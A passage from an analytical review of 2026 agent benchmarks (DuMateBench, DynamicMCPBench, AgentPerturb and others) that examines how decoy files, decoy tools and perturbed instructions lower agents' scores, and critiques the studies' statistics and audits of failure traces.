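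A third possibility is that the model never saw many of the decoys. According to Huanqiu's *百度搭子DuMate一天连登PinchBench与DeepResearch双榜首,成全球最能打的龙虾*, a rather promotional news report from May, DuMate's harness selects background information for each task to reduce interference from redundant material. Running DuMate with this feature switched off would test this.

The benchmark also favored DuMate, because the tasks come from DuMate's own users and the folders can include files that DuMate made earlier in the session. Its developers may have already improved it on similar work. Six of the paper's 15 authors, including all three corresponding authors, list Baidu as their employer. An independent test on another company's folders would be much stronger evidence that DuMate resists decoys. This objection applies less to the losses of the other four harnesses.

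### Problems with the noise test

OpenClaw's small loss in points is weak evidence of its robustness. It scored between 73 and 79 with the three other models in the benchmark but only 58 with Claude Opus 4.8, so something about that pairing worked badly. It also passed only 61% of the checklist items, which suggests that it often failed to deliver the required files. If it produced nothing in a quarter of the tasks even without decoys, decoys could lower its scores only on the other three-quarters, where the average loss would be 12.7 points (9.49/0.75).

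The decoys also test different things. Using an exact duplicate does no harm, but using an old version can lead to a wrong answer. A conflicting value might make the task ambiguous if nothing in the folder shows which value is current. The agent would then do best to point out the conflict, but it's unclear whether the scoring rewards that. Niu and colleagues don't break down the losses by type of decoy or report which files the agents opened.

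Using the wrong document can't explain all of the loss. Only 40 of the 200 tasks are labeled as involving reading office documents. If decoys had harmed only those tasks, the average loss could not exceed 20 points, even if all 40 fell from a perfect score to zero. Hermes lost slightly more than 20 points, so decoys must also have affected other tasks, perhaps ones that involved editing documents or processing data with code.

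Decoys can also waste time. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), adding decoy records led a DeepSeek agent to make 1.65 more information requests per case on average, while the share of cases in which it acted fell by only 2.3 percentage points. In DuMateBench, an agent could run out of time if it spends too long sorting through files. But Claude Code normally averaged far less than the 30-minute limit, so timeouts probably explain little of its loss.

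### Decoy tools did less harm

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, July 2026) found almost no effect from a different kind of decoy, extra tools. It tested agents with tools from 121 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. In the standard setup, the agent gets the tools it needs plus eight decoys, half of which have the same name as a tool on another server.

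Kamiński and colleagues raised the share of these same-name decoys from none to all. Across 350 tasks, the accuracy of all five models stayed flat, and they used the right tool on the wrong server in only about 1% of runs. In a second experiment, the researchers predicted that decoys chosen for similarity to the right tool would raise this error rate by at least 15 points compared with random ones. The increase was 0.6 points for both models tested.

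These experiments changed the kind of decoy but apparently didn't remove decoys altogether. They show that look-alike tools did no more harm than other decoys, but not whether decoys in general do harm. In a separate test that changed the number of decoys, MiniMax-M3's success rate fell from 44% to 36% when it had to choose from all 1,168 tools in the catalogue, but each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

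Newer models seem to cope well with large numbers of tools. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of decoy tools from zero to the full set of more than 300. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their scores, while the scores of the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell markedly.

Look-alike tools can still mislead agents in other tests. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which measures how well agents use long-term memory, models chose the right tool 93.5% of the time with four random decoys but only 69.75% with four similar ones. That benchmark scores the choice of tool itself, whereas DynamicMCPBench allows extra calls, so an agent that tries a look-alike first can still pass.

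A harness that filters out decoy files could also hide files the agent needs. When a search program filtered tools instead, showing MiniMax-M3 only the eight that best matched the request, the selection included everything the agent needed in only 48% of tasks. The model's success rate fell from 44% to 24%.

### Why files might be harder to ignore

A tool comes with a description of what it does, and in DynamicMCPBench its name also includes its server. AgentPerturb tests what happens when someone edits the descriptions. A file's name may not show which version is newest. For example, budget_final.xlsx may be older than budget_v3.xlsx, and an agent may have to open both to find out. The two decoy failures in BioAgent Bench also began when the agent chose data by surface cues.

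Opening the wrong file brings its contents into the model's context, where they can distract the model from the right data, while an unused tool adds only its description. Lee and colleagues found that distractors resembling the useful material hurt the performance of most models the most, and that noise could lead agents to search repeatedly and collect more irrelevant text.

Kraishan found that agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values, and this may also apply to DuMateBench's decoy files. An outdated spreadsheet opens normally, whereas DynamicMCPBench replays saved tool results and returns an error when a call doesn't match a saved one.

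Agents may also fail to look for leftover data. In a shopping task from ComplexMCP, the cart already contained a banana, but the agent added the new items and checked out without looking. Li and colleagues found that assuming a clean starting point was the most common failure in their benchmark. A test can expose this failure by giving the agent a folder full of old drafts, but not by giving it a long list of tools.

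Some of the difference may come from the scoring. DynamicMCPBench checks whether the agent made the required calls and obtained the required values, but not whether its final answer is correct. An agent could call the right tool, use the wrong number in its answer, and still pass. DuMateBench grades the finished work, so the same mistake would normally lose points. A fairer comparison would place the same outdated price list in an extra file in some trials and have an extra tool return it in others, then grade the final answer in both.

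## AgentPerturb: missing, redundant and incorrect information

Most of the suites so far perturb one or two things, such as the files in a folder or the replies from a tool. *AgentPerturb* perturbs four: the user's request, the written procedure, the context from earlier in the conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. Xu, Han and colleagues, who released the suite in October 2026, change each in three ways. They remove information the agent needs, add material it doesn't, or introduce an error. The table shows their examples for a coding task.

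| Place | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | How long a cache should keep its data | An earlier request about something else | The wrong branch of the code |
| Procedure | A required approval | An old review process beside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Earlier context | The error log needed for the diagnosis | Discussion of another project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
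| Tool description | A required argument | Several names for one operation | "search-code" for a tool called search_code |

Ten models from mid-2026 attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks in the Codex CLI harness. Each task had one clean version and 12 perturbed versions, one per combination, so each model had 300 perturbed trials per benchmark.

In the first benchmark, *APEX-Agents*, agents do the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) report that experienced professionals expected the average task to take one to two hours. The second, Toolathlon, comes from *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In one of its tasks, the agent collects students' homework from emails, runs each program and enters the marks in the course software. A script then checks the final state.

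### How the edits are made

A language model writes each edit in the style of the original text, using a list of suggested techniques. To add redundant information to a user request, it writes at least 300 words of plausible backstory or digression, or repeats the main requirement. A second model then checks that only one place has changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to the right answer remains, and the task still runs. If an edit fails any check, the first model writes a new one.

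The "incorrect" edits are milder than the name suggests. The instructions call mostly for typos, capitalization errors and slightly wrong names, and forbid changing any number, date or amount. A stale price like those in GIGO-Bench would break this rule. Some edits went further, including one that pointed the agent to the wrong document.

The earlier context on APEX-Agents is also artificial. The tasks have no previous conversation, so the model invents one and then perturbs it. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the clean run includes an intact version of that conversation. If it doesn't, these trials measure the effect of both adding a conversation and introducing a flaw into it.

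When a task is missing an essential fact, the agent may be unable to finish it alone, and an ordinary grader would fail an agent that sensibly stopped to ask. AgentPerturb therefore adds a simulated user who supplies the fact when the agent asks for it. The correct answer stays the same, so the agent can still earn full marks, but it must first notice that the fact is missing.

This makes the perturbation solvable, but it also tests whether an agent tends to ask questions, which varies between runs. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, tested a newer version of the benchmark without perturbations and named the tendency to seek clarifying information as one of three main reasons why scores differed between runs (Mercor, 2026).

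### Which models lost the most

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Perturbed | Relative degradation | Toolathlon, clean | Perturbed | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
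| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

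All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. If the perturbations had no effect, the chance of all 20 scores falling would be about one in a million (0.5²⁰), so the perturbations clearly do some harm.

The size of the drop depends on how it is measured. The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. In points, the drop was much larger on APEX-Agents (15.3, against 6.6 on Toolathlon). Averaging the ten models' individual percentage drops gives 29.9% for Toolathlon, because some of the weakest models lost the largest shares of their scores.

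A high clean score doesn't guarantee robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, but it lost almost half of that score under perturbation, while GPT-5.6-Sol lost about 6%.

Some of the other contrasts are less reliable. Kimi-K3 looks like the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but its clean score was 28 points below that of the older Kimi-K2.6, so something other than the perturbations may have limited its performance. GLM-5.2's loss of 55.6% on Toolathlon is based on only four clean successes. With three clean successes, the same perturbed score would have been a loss of 41%. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 on Toolathlon can't come from 25 pass-or-fail tasks run once each, because it would mean 8.5 successes.

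Xu and colleagues also compared robustness with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of general ability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test could easily miss a moderate link. The three highest-ranked models lost, on average, less than half as much as the others. But the two DeepSeek models, which are one point apart on the index, lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected which parts of each task to perturb, which might have given it a slight advantage, though its loss on Toolathlon was close to the average.

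The APEX-Agents tasks in AgentPerturb seem to be unusually easy. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 85.5 on them without perturbations, but it scored 37.7% on the full benchmark, according to Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*. The gap is similar for Claude Opus 5, which scored 81.0 in AgentPerturb and 43.5% in Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. AgentPerturb gives partial credit and Mercor's leaderboard doesn't, but that probably explains only some of the difference. When Vidgen and colleagues scored the same runs both ways, partial credit raised the best model's score from 24.0% to 39.5%. Xu and colleagues describe their 25 tasks as the whole benchmark, but Vidgen and colleagues list 480. Xu and colleagues may have used a public sample, since Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now describes the full set as private.

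### Different weak points on the two benchmarks

On APEX-Agents, redundant information did more damage than missing or incorrect information, and edits to the procedure did more damage than edits anywhere else. On Toolathlon, missing information and edits to the user's request did the most damage. Both Toolathlon results are due to edits that removed information from the user's request, which did far more damage than any others.

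Toolathlon's prompts may explain this. They are deliberately short and vague, so that the agent has to work out details from the data it finds. Because they contain little unnecessary information, whatever the edit removes is likely to matter.

The finding that redundant information does the most harm on APEX-Agents is based mainly on two models. Scores for each type of edit exist for only five models on both benchmarks. Those five lost a combined 82.9 points on APEX-Agents, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for 68.6 of those points, or 83%. On Toolathlon, the five models' losses were much more even, between 4.9 and 9.0 points each.

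### A false description did more harm than a fake tool

Xu and colleagues, three of whom work at Tencent, broke down the results by type of tool edit for one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. The drop in the table is the fall in success compared with the clean runs of the same tasks.

| Edit | Trials | Drop in points | Net successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 | 4 |
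| Change the list of permitted actions | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Add a fake tool | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

One edit of the first kind changes the description of read_text_file to say, falsely, that it can read only certain types of file. The tool still works on other files, but an agent that believes the description won't try it on them and so never learns that the claim is false. A fake tool has no effect unless the agent calls it, and when the call fails, the agent can choose another tool. If a tool is missing, the agent can see that from the list and look for another way to open the file. Kraishan's results on explicit errors and plausible wrong values also suggest that agents recover more easily from problems they can detect.

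The explanation is convincing, but it rests on few trials. Rewritten descriptions reduced successes by a net four in 19 trials, and fake tools by a net one in 23. If these are treated as simple counts, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The two kinds of edit were also applied to different tasks.

### The cost of recovering

An agent can reach the right answer despite a perturbation and still waste a lot of work. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful trials used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, though the median barely changed. The model also achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens.

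The mean and the median can differ this much if a few trials use far more tokens than the rest. Suppose ten successful trials normally use 100,000 tokens each. Under perturbation, nine still do, but the tenth gets stuck in a loop and uses 830,000. The mean rises by 73%, to 173,000, while the median stays at 100,000. For someone paying for thousands of runs, the mean matters more than the median. A limit on tokens per run would remove much of the increase. The exact 73% figure isn't very reliable, however, because one or two extra loops could change it a lot.

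Successful runs used the most resources when tool descriptions were wrong. In a separate example, the earlier conversation named a folder and a search tool that didn't exist, and included an instruction to check the real tool definitions. The agent guessed at argument formats instead, and needed until step 6 to make a call that had worked at step 2 in the clean run.

### The missing multiple

One APEX-Agents task asks how much value an acquisition adds to the company making it. Investors value the acquirer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings (measured by EBITDA, profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). The acquirer is buying a business with earnings of $466 million for 4.5 times that amount. If investors apply the higher multiple to the new earnings too, the value added is

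(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million

The perturbation removed the 17.1 from a rough plan in the earlier conversation. The figure still appeared twice in the slide deck that the agent had been given. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and then calculated

4.5 × 466 = $2,097.0 million

This is the price of the business, not the value that buying it adds. The request also gave the agent a clue by telling it to hold the acquirer's multiples constant. The agent would probably have found the gap if it had considered what those multiples were for, but it dismissed the instruction as irrelevant.

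The agent could have recovered by rereading the deck or asking the user. AgentPerturb's rule for missing information is built around asking, and it's unclear whether an agent that found 17.1 in the deck on its own would have got full marks. It should, since it would have solved the problem without bothering the user.

In another case, the agent had to decide whether a company's published profit-margin guidance required an additional Form 8-K, a notice that US companies file after certain events. The perturbed plan pointed to an internal policy note instead of past filings. The agent correctly concluded that the relevant rule covers only completed periods. But it then deferred to a lawyer's draft memo, without ever opening the final memo, and said the filing was required.

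### Thirty failures with almost no doubt

To see how often agents notice a problem, Xu and colleagues read the traces of 30 trials in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after passing the clean version. They graded each trace by the highest level of awareness the agent showed.

| Grade | What the agent wrote | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | No sign that anything might be wrong | 27 |
| A2 | A passing doubt | 2 |
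| A3 | A clear, sustained statement of a problem | 1 |
| A4 | A suspicion that an instruction, the context or a tool was faulty | 0 |

The agent in the A3 trace decided it couldn't complete the task and stopped, without asking the user or checking the source again. The most common first mistake, in 13 of the 30 trials, was to accept a bad value and carry it through to the answer.

Some of these agents had little reason to suspect their instructions, since redundant text contains no error and an agent can also fail by bad luck. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 failures involved each type of edit. The grades also reflect only doubts that the agent wrote down.

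More importantly, the audit can't show whether doubt helps, because it leaves out every trial where the agent noticed a problem and then succeeded. The two hypothetical cases below each cover 100 perturbed trials and would produce exactly the audit's results.

| | Doubt, then success | Doubt, then failure | No doubt, success | No doubt, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt usually leads to recovery | 57 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
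| Doubt never leads to recovery | 0 | 3 | 70 | 27 |

In the first case, the agent recovers 95% of the time when it expresses doubt and 33% of the time when it doesn't. In the second, the agent rarely expresses doubt, and doing so doesn't help it recover. Grading the successful perturbed trials in the same way would show which case is closer to the truth.

### How many of these failures are bad luck?

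AgentPerturb ran each version of a task only once per model, so an agent would sometimes pass the clean version and fail a perturbed one by chance. An agent with an 80% success rate on both versions would do this in 16% of pairs. It would fail the clean version and pass the perturbed one equally often, so these chance differences tend to cancel out in average scores, but not in an audit that collects only pairs with a clean pass and a perturbed failure. AgentPerturb also compares all 12 perturbed trials with the same clean trial. If an agent passes the clean trial and its success rate stays at 80%, it has a 93% chance of failing at least one of the 12 (1 − 0.8¹²).

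An agent's results can vary between runs even when the task is unperturbed. Mercor ran GPT-5.6 Sol four times on each of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks and got mixed results on 99 of them. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and failure over five identical runs.

Kimi-K3, the apparent winner on APEX-Agents, is particularly inconsistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of trials but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials and passed all 20 on 47.5% of tasks.

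On Toolathlon, an estimated 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's successes would turn into failures on a plain rerun. The model attempted each of the 108 tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 51.9% of them and every time on 20.4%, so 31.5% had mixed results. If two of a mixed task's three runs are picked at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the first is a success and the second a failure. Across all tasks, 10.5% of pairs would therefore go from success to failure. Since 38.6% of runs succeeded, that is about 27% of successes (10.5/38.6).

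DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results under perturbation look similar. Its clean score of 28.0 means it passed seven of the 25 tasks. It failed 20 of the 84 perturbed trials of those seven tasks, or 24%. By this measure, its failure rate was no higher than rerunning the tasks would have produced with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But luck should also have turned some failures into passes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 64 of its 300 perturbed trials, and its 84 trials on the seven tasks it had passed in the clean run, minus the 20 failures, account for all 64. So it seems never to have passed any of the 18 tasks it had failed in the clean run, despite 12 more attempts at each. Luck could still explain this if those 18 tasks were beyond the model and it had a 76% chance of passing each of the other seven. But then it would have passed all seven in the clean run only about 15% of the time (0.76⁷). The perturbations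 probably caused some of the 20 failures, but it's impossible to say which.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which repeats runs without perturbations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 92.3% of tasks at least once in five attempts, the best result of any model, but its consistency was only middling. These results don't show whether the perturbations caused its failures in the audit. Running each of the audit's 13 tasks ten more times without perturbations, 130 trials in all, would show how often the model fails them anyway.

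### Ten failures and a 41-point fall

Xu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the audit because its APEX-Agents score fell from 88.0 to 47.0. They say they inspected every trial in which it passed the clean task and failed the perturbed one, but only ten of those 30 trials come from APEX-Agents. Ten failures seem too few to explain such a large fall.

A clean score of 88.0 is equivalent to full marks on 22 of the 25 tasks. Each task has 12 perturbed versions, so the same score across all 300 perturbed trials would be equivalent to full marks on 264. The actual perturbed score of 47.0 is equivalent to full marks on 141. The difference is 123 trials' worth of marks, and ten complete failures account for only ten of those.

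Partial credit could account for the difference. If ten of the 264 trials scored zero, the other 254 would have to average no more than about 0.56. The typical perturbed trial would then be half-finished or partly wrong, and the audit, which covered only failures, would have left out most of the damage.

The clean scores make this a little hard to believe. Eight of the ten models have clean APEX-Agents scores that are multiples of four, as 25 all-or-nothing results would produce. If the perturbed trials were also mostly all-or-nothing, at least 123 went from success to failure, and the audit covered at most 8% of them. Publishing the score of each trial would settle the question.

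The audit does little to explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so badly on APEX-Agents, because two-thirds of the audited traces come from Toolathlon, where the model lost a smaller share of its score than average.
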